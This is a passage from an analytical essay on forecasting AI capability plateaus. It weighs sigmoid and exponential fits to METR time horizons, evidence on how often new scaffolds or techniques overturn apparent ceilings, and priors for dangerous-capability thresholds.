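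Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR admits that its setup was probably inefficient. It expects a more efficient setup to reach the same speeds for less money, but probably not higher speeds. METR's explanation is that an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon uses up those within its reach, so a second run on the improved program finds little new. More tokens won't help such an agent, but a technique that let it find other kinds of improvement could.

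## S-curves fitted to AI progress over time

Many published S-curves plot scores against release date instead of effort. Each point is a new model's score, usually in whatever scaffold suited it at the time, so both the weights and the techniques change from one point to the next. A forecast based on such a curve can therefore fail even if nobody underestimated an existing model. These failures are still relevant to evaluators, who, like the forecasters, have to decide how much to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

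### A sigmoid through METR's time horizons

The best-known data are METR's time horizons. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's chance of success against the time a skilled person needs for the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

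Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's own data fit a plateau at least as well. They took the 15 models that METR labels state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The fitted inflection is 6 June 2025, about five months before the last model, and sigmoid fits tend to put it near the latest data whether or not growth has slowed. Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but a rough estimate is possible. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the inflection, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released two months after it, about 137. Since the inflection is at half the ceiling, $\gamma$ is probably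 around four hours.

METR rejects logistic fits to these data. It sees no sign of slowing, and it notes that small differences in the data can yield "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a two-part model, which separates a model's base ability from its *reasoning*, the ability to work through a problem in text before answering:

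$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,[1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)]$$

Both $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids in the release date, and the $r$ term drops out for non-reasoning models. The fitted inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, which was then four months away. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

The split between the two parts is hard to verify. Every model in the data released after October 2024 could reason, so the data after that date show only the product of the two curves. Flat base ability with fast-growing reasoning would produce the same horizons as the reverse.

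### Errors in minutes and errors in ratios

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error on the 15 horizons, in minutes:

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part, sigmoids | Success on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
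| Two-part, exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid's low error is much less impressive than it looks. If a curve predicts twice the true horizon, the squared error in minutes is 4 for a model with a horizon of 2 minutes and 14,400 for one with a horizon of 2 hours. A fit that minimises squared errors in minutes therefore follows the latest few models and is barely affected by the early ones. METR fits a straight line to logarithms, where an error of a factor of two counts the same at any horizon, so its curve follows the older models more closely but loses some accuracy on recent ones. Missing one recent model by 71 minutes would account for the METR curve's entire error of 340.

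The two-part models confirm that the target of the fit matters a great deal. When $\gamma_2$ is zero, the exponential version becomes METR's curve and the sigmoid version becomes the single sigmoid. A more general curve can't fit worse than its own special case if both are fitted to the same target. The two-part models have about eight times the error of the simple ones because they were fitted to a different target.

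Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also note that they measured the errors on the same points they used for fitting, and that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's curve.

### Products of sigmoids

The more interesting part of the paper is a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply each other's effects. Let $x$ be time, and suppose there are $k$ technologies with inflections spaced $\alpha \geq 2$ apart:

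$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the growth rate of $f$ is the sum of the growth rates of the separate technologies. Each contributes a rate of nearly 1 before its inflection and nearly 0 afterwards. At first $f$ grows like $e^{kx}$. Between the first and last inflections, it is approximately

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

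and after the last one it stays between ¼ and 1. Over a short stretch this looks exponential, but the growth rate drops at every inflection. With five technologies, doubling takes about five times as long between the fourth and fifth inflections as it did before the first.

A steadier exponential comes from terms like the $1 + \gamma_2 r$ in the two-part model, where a technology has almost no effect before it arrives and later multiplies the horizon by a fixed amount. As an invented example, let the horizon start at 1 minute and let a new technology arrive every two years, each eventually multiplying the horizon by ten:

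$$h(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\left[1 + 9\,\sigma(2(t - 2i))\right]$$

The table gives the horizon in minutes if the second, third or fourth technology is the last.

| Year | 2 technologies | 3 technologies | 4 technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 54 | 63 | 63 |
| 6 | 98 | 541 | 628 |
| 8 | 100 | 984 | 5,409 |

In year 3 the columns differ by about 2%, far less than the error in any measured time horizon. By year 8 they range from under 2 hours to 90 hours. The long-run forecast depends almost entirely on $k$, and the early data contain hardly any information about it.

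Aircraft speed records are a real example of staggered technologies. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes how propellers gave way to turbojets, and turbojets to ramjets, as each improved and then reached its limit. Ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody would pay for a successor. Speed records from the turbojet years could not have shown that ramjets would be the last step.

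Ge and colleagues set the number of technologies in their model at two. They acknowledge that the model plateaus unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that judging whether to expect one requires domain knowledge. The chance of such a breakthrough is the same unknown as $q$, the probability of a better method in the earlier discussion of a single model.

### What the next models did

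By the time the preprint appeared, METR had already published a horizon above the single sigmoid's probable ceiling. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts that model's horizon at about five hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Alexander points to a chart with the next model marked on it, and gives the preprint first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

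METR's seven-month doubling trend was also too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 162 minutes, it gives about three and a half hours for early February, which is below the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The two-part model should have missed by a similar amount, since its values were similar to those of METR's curve over this period.

A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported rapid improvement that was becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable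 Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The two-part model had forecast a levelling-off from about July.

#### A different set of tasks

The November update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, so its results aren't quite comparable with the 15 points that Ge and colleagues fitted. METR needed the new tasks because its old suite had too few long ones, and from May 2026 it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Once models could solve nearly every task in a fixed set, the measured horizon would level off even if the models kept improving.

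Changing the tasks can also change the trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier revision in January 2026 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which considerably raised METR's estimate of the recent rate of progress. But the doubling time seems robust to errors in the human completion times. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for those errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error affected all models alike, the later readings would still exceed the four-hour ceiling, because both would rise or fall together. The analysis could not test whether METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

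Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Yet the leading models' time horizons doubled faster after passing half an hour, when this pattern might have suggested a slowdown.

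Progress on checkable software tasks may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October. This is a serious objection to reading a time horizon as the length of a real assignment, but it doesn't support the sigmoid fit, which was a claim about METR's tasks.

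#### Plausibility or forecast?

In their defence, Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. One new model's results can't refute the claim that progress might plateau at some point.

But they also made a stronger claim, that the data did not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons" and that the inflection had already passed. Results from later models conflicted with both parts of this claim. *Position*, the version for the machine learning conference ICML, keeps the disclaimer about forecasting but replaces the original title's question with a flat statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The weaker claim holds up better. Fifteen data points could not settle which curve was right, which is also a reason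 to distrust an inflection dated to the day.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used a better test because it scored each curve on models released after those used to fit it. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to an initial set of models, predicted later ones, then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

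It did this for four measures: the logarithm of METR's horizon, Epoch's general capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. On the first three, progress had clearly sped up relative to a straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

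WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

Epoch and Ge et al. agree that reasoning made a large difference from late 2024, but disagree about what the data imply for later years. Epoch's test can't settle that disagreement, because none of its eight curves levels off. The test also can't isolate the technique responsible, since longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months.

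Progress may have sped up again since. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on one benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That October was four months after the fitted inflection. METR was uncertain about the cause of the speedup.

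### Lindy's law

If sigmoid fits can't predict when a trend will end, we need another default. Alexander would rather model the process itself, as epidemiologists do, but for a trend that we don't understand at all he proposes *Lindy's law*, which holds that a trend can be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

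These figures match a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. If a trend has lasted $a$ years, the probability that it lasts at least $s$ more is

$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+s}$$

With $a = 7$, this equals one half at $s = 7$, and the chance of ending within two years is $1 - 7/9$, or about 22%.

The result depends heavily on the start date. Alexander counts from a trend's last change of shape. Epoch found such a change in 2024, and with $a = 2$ the chance of another within two years is 50%. Counting from GPT-1's release in 2018 lowers that chance to 20%. Whichever date is used, the law gives the time until the trend next changes shape, and the new shape could be steeper. The 2024 change was an acceleration, so the chance of a plateau within two years should be lower than the chance of a change.

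Someone who knows nothing else about a trend also has no basis for choosing which quantity to apply the law to. If it is applied to the horizon instead of to time, the ceiling has an even chance of being less than twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues partly blamed this prior for early estimates of the ceiling coming out at twice the latest value. An exponential trend that doubles every seven months would reach that level in seven months. Applying the law to time gives the trend seven more years, which is 12 doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. The same rule can therefore produce both Alexander's default and the early plateau he makes fun of, depending on which quantity it is applied to. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of what drives the trend, such as how fast developers can add computing power and how often they find new techniques.

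Alexander's argument shifts the burden of proof. Someone who predicts growth will stop this year needs a reason beyond the fact that all growth stops eventually. His other examples are solar power and birth rates, where forecasters kept predicting an imminent levelling-off. But he picked these forecasts because they failed, so they don't tell us how often such forecasts fail.

### Boundaries that held and one that moved

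Sigmoids have done better on a narrower task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score developers can reach with a given amount of initial training compute, and whether that score changes as techniques improve. They plotted scores against compute, but tested the fits over time by fitting a curve to one period's models and checking it against the next period's.

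They used thousands of openly available models, many of them fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For each benchmark, they fitted the 98th percentile of scores as a sigmoid function of log compute, so about 98% of models should fall below this boundary. They split the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, the later ones three months long. On four of the six benchmarks, covering knowledge, science questions and general reasoning, the share of the next period's models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of 98%.

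This standard is looser than it seems. An error of 2 points in the wrong direction means that 4% of new models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended, and the measure does not reflect how far above it they are. A flat line that did not depend on compute had an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, against 2.2 for the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues also compared periods only over the range of compute they had in common, so the test did not require extrapolating to larger models.

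A more convincing test covered about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were missing from the original leaderboard. The old boundaries still lay above the best of these models on most tasks, even though reasoning models had spread in the meantime.

The main exception was competition mathematics, where newer models kept beating the boundary. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable mathematics score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this growth could come from longer initial training, since later models of the same size may have used more compute. At fixed compute, the mathematics boundary moved mainly for models with the most compute and hardly at all for small ones.

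The pattern fits the idea of shared bottlenecks, since better reasoning improves mathematics more than it makes up for missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise any of their boundaries at the same compute. They would detect this when too many new models scored above the boundary, so they would refit it only after those models had come out.

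## How often new techniques have overturned plateaus

We can't use scores from one method to estimate $q$, the probability that someone finds a better method while a release decision is in force. The natural place to look is the historical record of how often a new technique has lifted a model well above its apparent plateau.

Few published studies compare two methods on the same model, and even fewer show that the old method had plateaued. Most of these studies were published because the new technique worked.

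### What to count

A plateau should mean that a measured returns curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, used a threshold of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in effort. A single low score isn't enough to show a plateau, because more effort with the same method might have raised it.

The new technique should also beat the plateau by a reasonable minimum, such as five points and at least twice the standard error. Without the five-point minimum, even a tiny improvement would count as overturning the plateau if the test were large enough. The BroRL training run gained 0.33 points over the old recipe at equal compute, so that result would not count.

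The count should include jumps from new techniques applied to unchanged weights. Jumps from further training that takes little compute should go in a separate column, and jumps from new models should be left out. This excludes one of the best-known jumps in the field, the steep rise in scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI when reasoning models arrived.

A rate also needs a denominator. One option is *plateau-years*, the total time across all plateaus from when each is measured until someone overturns it or the count ends. Calendar time is easy to measure, but a model that everyone has abandoned keeps adding years in which nobody is looking for a better method. Another option is to count the techniques tried, which measures the search directly but only works if people report their failures.

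### Hacking puzzles in a better scaffold

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. In each one, a model types commands to find a hidden string of text. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original 2023 paper, and Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 (about 29%). In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that they had solved 81 of the 85 tasks they considered usable (95%).

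The jump from 29% to 95% is partly due to better models. The useful comparison is for GPT-4o, which Turtayev and colleagues ran in both the original scaffold and their own:

| Scaffold | Planner | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| Original | None | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| New | None | 5 | 78 (92%) |
| New | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 (93%) |
| New | o1-preview | 5 | 81 (95%) |

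When GPT-4o was the only model used, the score rose by 42 points with half as many attempts. That version of the model dates from 6 August 2024, so the delay was less than four months.

Most of the changes were mundane. The original scaffold allowed 10 actions, showed the model only its last five, and cut each command's output to 500 characters. The new one allowed 30 turns, kept the full history, showed up to 3,500 characters of output, and came with common hacking tools installed. It also used *ReAct*, which prompts the model to write down a thought before each action. Turtayev and colleagues considered this their most important improvement. Removing other components one at a time lowered the score by only 2 to 8 tasks, with the largest drop coming from turning off a feature that forces the model's replies into a fixed format.

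Longer runs don't explain the gain. When limited to 10 turns per attempt, the new scaffold still solved 77 tasks with at most 50 actions on each, while the old scaffold could use up to 100.

Memorised answers are a more serious worry, because models sometimes guessed the answers to unrelated tasks. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Even if all nine were memorised and helped only the new scaffold, GPT-4o would still have gained 27 tasks. However, the model may also have seen answers that this check missed.

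By the rule above, this did not overturn a plateau, because the original scaffold's score was still rising steeply when testing stopped. Going from one attempt to 10 had added 20 points. If each further tenfold increase had added another 20, the old scaffold would have matched the new one after about 1,300 attempts. InterCode is strong evidence that early testers underestimated what models could do, but nobody had shown that the old method had levelled off.

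The benchmark is no longer useful for leading models, but in September 2026 *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) still applied it to small models that people can run on their own machines.

Turtayev and colleagues cite a similar result from Google's Project Naptime, where better agent design raised scores on two of Meta's security tests from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%. They don't say whether the same model produced both scores in each pair, so these cases need checking before they are counted.

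Scaffolds can still make a large difference to recent models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), several AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini without changing its weights. On 3,900 test items, GPT-5.4-mini did far better with the best scaffold than with none. A scaffold it built itself helped somewhat, but it reached its highest scores only with scaffolds built by stronger models. A model's headroom may therefore grow when a stronger model comes out, even if nobody changes the older one. However, the comparison was with the bare model, not with a method that had reached a plateau.

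### Chain of thought and compute-equivalent gains

*Chain-of-thought prompting*, introduced in 2022, gives a model a few worked examples so that it reasons step by step before answering. Davidson and colleagues included it in their 2023 survey of techniques, where most compute-equivalent gains were above 5 and some were above 20.

Calculating the exact gain requires knowing how much training compute would produce the same score without the technique. Published results often didn't include this, so Davidson and colleagues settled for a rough figure or a lower bound by comparing two models. For instance, on two sets of mathematics problems, chain of thought improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about nine times the compute, which gives a gain of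 about 9. On a letter-joining task, chain of thought helped more than going from 8 billion parameters to 540 billion, for a gain above 67. Improvements on several other tests were smaller.

Where two models didn't give a direct answer, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points. If multiplying compute by $r$ adds $b$ points and the technique adds $\Delta$, then

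$$\text{gain} = r^{\Delta/b}$$

One technique, training a checking model on feedback about each step of a solution rather than only the final answer, added about 8 points on a mathematics test. Using 200 times as much compute had added 20 points on the same test, so the technique's gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

This measure becomes unreliable where extra compute barely raises scores. If 200 times the compute had added only 4 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of 40,000. On one mathematics benchmark, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for cleaner training data combined with majority voting, and they considered some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high. A huge gain may mean that the technique was very good or that extra training compute barely helped on that test.

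A flat curve across model sizes is also not a plateau in the sense used here. It shows that a bigger model won't help under one prompting method, but the existing model might still have improved with more attempts or tokens. Chain of thought is therefore a doubtful example of an overturned plateau, even though it clearly improved models without changing their weights.

Davidson and colleagues also found much smaller gains from chain of thought when they used results from newer models. One reason is that the largest PaLM model had trained on too little text for its size. A version trained on more text would have scored higher without chain of thought, so the technique would have appeared to add less.

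#### Why a survey of successes overstates the rate

Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does best, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They are also more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes the technique look good. Both habits inflate the reported gains. A survey also can't show how often new techniques succeed, because most failed techniques were never published.

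Suppose researchers try 100 techniques and 10 of them work. They publish nine of the successes and five of the failures. A reader who surveys those 14 papers would see a 64% success rate, when the true rate is 10%.

### Techniques that gave little or nothing

Papers about successes do report some failures. AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, combined six changes to how a model was trained and how it chose its answers. As the developers added them one by one to a model with a billion parameters, the share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six changes lowered the score, though the drops were small enough to be noise. The fourth change added 3.8 of the 5.5 points gained overall.

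A technique can also work well on one task and not on another. *Tree of thoughts* has a model explore several lines of reasoning and keep the most promising ones. In the paper that introduced it, it clearly beat simpler prompting on three puzzle and writing tasks, at roughly 100 times the cost of a single chain of thought. When Turtayev and colleagues tried it on their remaining hacking puzzles, it did no better than their existing scaffold. Toolformer, a model trained to use several tools, improved at arithmetic and factual questions but not noticeably at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

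Scaffolding can make a model worse. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested ways of structuring a model's reasoning about where competing shops should locate. Splitting the work into separate phases lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on all eight questions. The paper suggests that a scaffold helps when it supplies something the model lacks and can hurt when it duplicates reasoning the model already does. Eight questions on one topic are weak evidence for such a general rule, but the rule would help explain why some techniques stop helping as models improve.

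The most useful examples of new techniques failing to overturn a plateau come from METR, because it published its scaffold comparisons even when they showed no major improvement. Besides the comparisons described earlier, of Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) lists trials with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. None of these five pairings of a model with a rival scaffold overturned a plateau.

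The five methods did not differ much, however. Codex is a simple loop, much like METR's most basic scaffold. The scaffold METR used for GPT-5 was more elaborate, with one copy of the model giving advice, several proposing actions and others rating the proposals. Some of the failures also looked fixable. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan before noticing that the solution was poor. METR doubted that a version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex would more than double the time horizon, but that still leaves room for a large gain.

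The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world use came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart missed it because METR didn't test models inside them. A reply points out that METR had tested both. The two positions are compatible if the products help mainly when a person checks in on the work, as most users do, because METR's agents worked alone.

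### Jumps in other technologies

Other technologies have much longer records. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarised a search by the research group AI Impacts for jumps in nearly 40 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of Atlantic crossings. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten jumps clearly represented more than a century of progress. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, and 32% of trends had at least one.

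That 32% is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* mostly examined cases that seemed likely to be discontinuous. It also found 88 jumps of all sizes from only 63 events, since one event can break several trends. Similarly, one scaffold could beat the plateaus on ten benchmarks, and those would not be ten independent discoveries.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* took a less selective sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them (24%) had shown a big jump and guessed that closer study would confirm about a third of those, or 8% of the sample. As a small check on that guess, AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and confirmed big jumps in three. The author had marked nearly all eight as possible big jumps.

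Among technologies that jumped, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The post converts this to a chance of about 1% a year. The average leaves out technologies that never jumped, so the rate for a randomly chosen technology would be lower.

The size of a jump measured in years of earlier progress depends heavily on how flat the earlier trend was, a weakness this measure shares with the compute-equivalent gain. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, or about 11 centimetres a century. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, was a huge advance by any standard, but a building only 11 centimetres above that linear trend would also have been a century ahead of it.

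Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, travelled about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liners. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the speed of ships alone, but someone who also followed aeroplanes might have. Similarly, a tester could anticipate some jumps in AI capability by tracking elicitation methods that don't yet beat the best one.

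Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, were harder to predict. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but researchers found a material that superconducts at about that temperature in 1986 and one that does so above 90 kelvin in 1987. The ceilings that evaluators fit to AI capability data have less theoretical support than the 30-kelvin limit had.

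#### Waiting times between improvements

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to measuring plateau-years. It uses 804 years of data on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer storage and batteries. It models each technology as a series of flat stretches separated by steps, where a step is any improvement in the best product on sale. The table shows the average wait between steps. The last column is the chance of a step within a year, assuming the chance stays constant over time.

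| Technology | Average wait (years) | Chance of a step within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic storage | 1.25 | 55% |
| LCD screens | 3.29 | 26% |
| Median of the 25 technologies | 4.52 | 20% |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 14.02 | 7% |
| Incandescent lamps | 19.73 | 5% |

The median of 20% a year is about 200 times the rate of jumps worth a century of progress in the AI Impacts data. The two samples differ in other ways, but much of the gap must come from the minimum jump size, because Sood and colleagues count even tiny improvements. An estimate of $q$ is therefore hard to interpret without a stated minimum.

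Sood and colleagues also tested forecasts of the final five years of data. The figures below are for the versions that used no extra information about each market, and the errors are on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Median error |
|---|---|
| Steps and waits | 0.20 |
| No change | 0.24 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 |
| Bass curve (another S-curve) | 0.28 |
| Gompertz curve (another S-curve) | 0.31 |
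| Exponential growth | 0.45 |

The model with explicit steps did best, but assuming no change beat every S-curve. Most plateaus in these data were a good guide to the next few years. That offers little reassurance to an evaluator who needs to avoid rare large misses, because median error doesn't reflect them.

### From counts to a yearly probability

Suppose overturns happen at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per plateau-year, and that someone has counted $k$ of them in $T$ plateau-years. Dividing $k$ by $T$ gives a rate, but it would be zero whenever $k$ is zero, however short the record. A *Jeffreys prior*, a standard starting point for an unknown rate, avoids this. It is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$ here, and has the effect of adding half an overturn to the count. The probability of at least one overturn in the next year is then

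$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+1}\right)^{k + 1/2}$$

The first two rows below use invented counts to show how the formula behaves, and the other two use real cases. Each interval gives the yearly probabilities consistent with that row's count.

| Count | Overturns | Plateau-years | Chance within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, several overturns | 3 | 10 | 28% | 8–55% |
| Illustrative, none | 0 | 10 | 5% | 0–22% |
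| METR's comparisons only | 0 | 0.75 | 35% | 0–96% |
| METR's comparisons and InterCode | 1 | 1.08 | 63% | 9–99% |

For the real cases, GPT-5 had been out about six months and Opus 4.5 nearly three when METR published its comparison. GPT-4o adds four months and one overturned plateau if InterCode counts, but the strict rule would exclude InterCode because its curve was still rising. These durations are generous because they treat each model as having been on a plateau since its release.

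The real cases are thus consistent with almost any answer. Even the 35% comes mostly from the prior, because nine months without an overturn is very little evidence. Including Li and Shi's programming experiment would raise the estimate further, because they measured a plateau and the method that beat it in the same study, which adds an overturn but no waiting time.

Selection bias, however, could easily mean the true figure is lower. InterCode is in the count because someone found a better scaffold and wrote a paper about it. If 20 similar models had each gone four months without a better method, and nobody had reported it, including them would lower the last row from 63% to 17%.

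Counting techniques instead of years gives a somewhat firmer result. With the equivalent prior for a success rate, METR's record of no successes in five techniques implies an 8% chance that the next one will succeed, with a 95% interval of 0 to 38%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 28% for the next five techniques and 54% for the next 20, so the risk can be substantial if many people are trying, even when each technique is unlikely to work. These figures assume that new techniques are as promising as those METR tried and that their outcomes are independent given the success rate.

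The constant rate is also doubtful. In the AI Impacts data, 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it also holds for elicitation, new techniques overturn plateaus in clusters, and a first success would be a reason to expect another soon.

The earlier example of a release decision used a $q$ of 25%. The record is consistent with that figure but gives little reason to prefer it to 5% or 60%. Evaluators could narrow the range fairly quickly by registering each plateau when they measure it and logging every technique they try afterwards. Following 20 plateaus for six months would provide the 10 plateau-years in the illustrative rows, though the data would be less informative if the same few techniques were tested on all of them.

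## Wider priors and models of technique arrival

An evaluator who has measured a plateau can forecast better than the fitted ceiling alone, even with only a rough idea of how often new techniques push performance past a plateau. The simpler method is to widen the error bars around the ceiling, and a more ambitious one is to model the arrival of new techniques directly.

We can apply both to the earlier plateau, which had a fitted ceiling of 42% with a standard error of 2 points. Suppose a score of 60% would call for extra safeguards. That threshold is nine standard errors above the fitted ceiling, so the fit alone implies practically no chance of crossing it.

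### Lower bounds and repeated fits

The most cautious option is to report the fitted ceiling as a lower bound. This assumes only that the fit isn't too high, since anyone who learns of a better method can still use the old one. If the fitted ceiling is already above the threshold, the lower bound is enough to justify safeguards. But it can't show that a model is below the threshold, because a ceiling of "at least 42%" could be 43% or 95%.

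Modis's practice of refitting with different weights and favouring the highest ceiling gives a definite number. He intends it for fits that flatten too early, and in *Forecasting* he adds that the choice needs a good justification. A fit to a long plateau has little of that bias left to correct. If an evaluator made five fits with independent errors of 2 points, the highest would average about 44%, and real refits would differ less because they share the same data. None would come near 60%, because they all describe method 1.

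### Heavy-tailed priors on the ceiling

A *heavy-tailed* prior gives large surprises a small but not negligible probability. Using one for method 1's own ceiling, $A_1$, helps when the data stop before the inflection point, because early scores hardly constrain $A_1$. After 600 attempts on a plateau, though, the data outweigh almost any prior on $A_1$. To allow for new techniques, forecasters have to put the prior on the gap between $A_1$ and $A^*$, the highest ceiling anyone reaches while the decision is in force. Scores from method 1 don't constrain that gap, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the prior.

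Percentage points are an awkward unit for the gap because scores stop at 100%. *Log-odds* avoid this problem:

$$\ell(A) = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}$$

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. This raises a ceiling from 42% to 66%, but from 97% to only 98.9%. Raising a ceiling from 42% to 60% takes an increase of 0.73 in log-odds.

The table shows four possible distributions for the gap. The first three have the same scale, equal to the standard error of the fit.

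| Distribution of the gap | Chance that the best ceiling exceeds 60% |
|---|---|
| Normal | Less than 1 in $10^{18}$ |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.6% |
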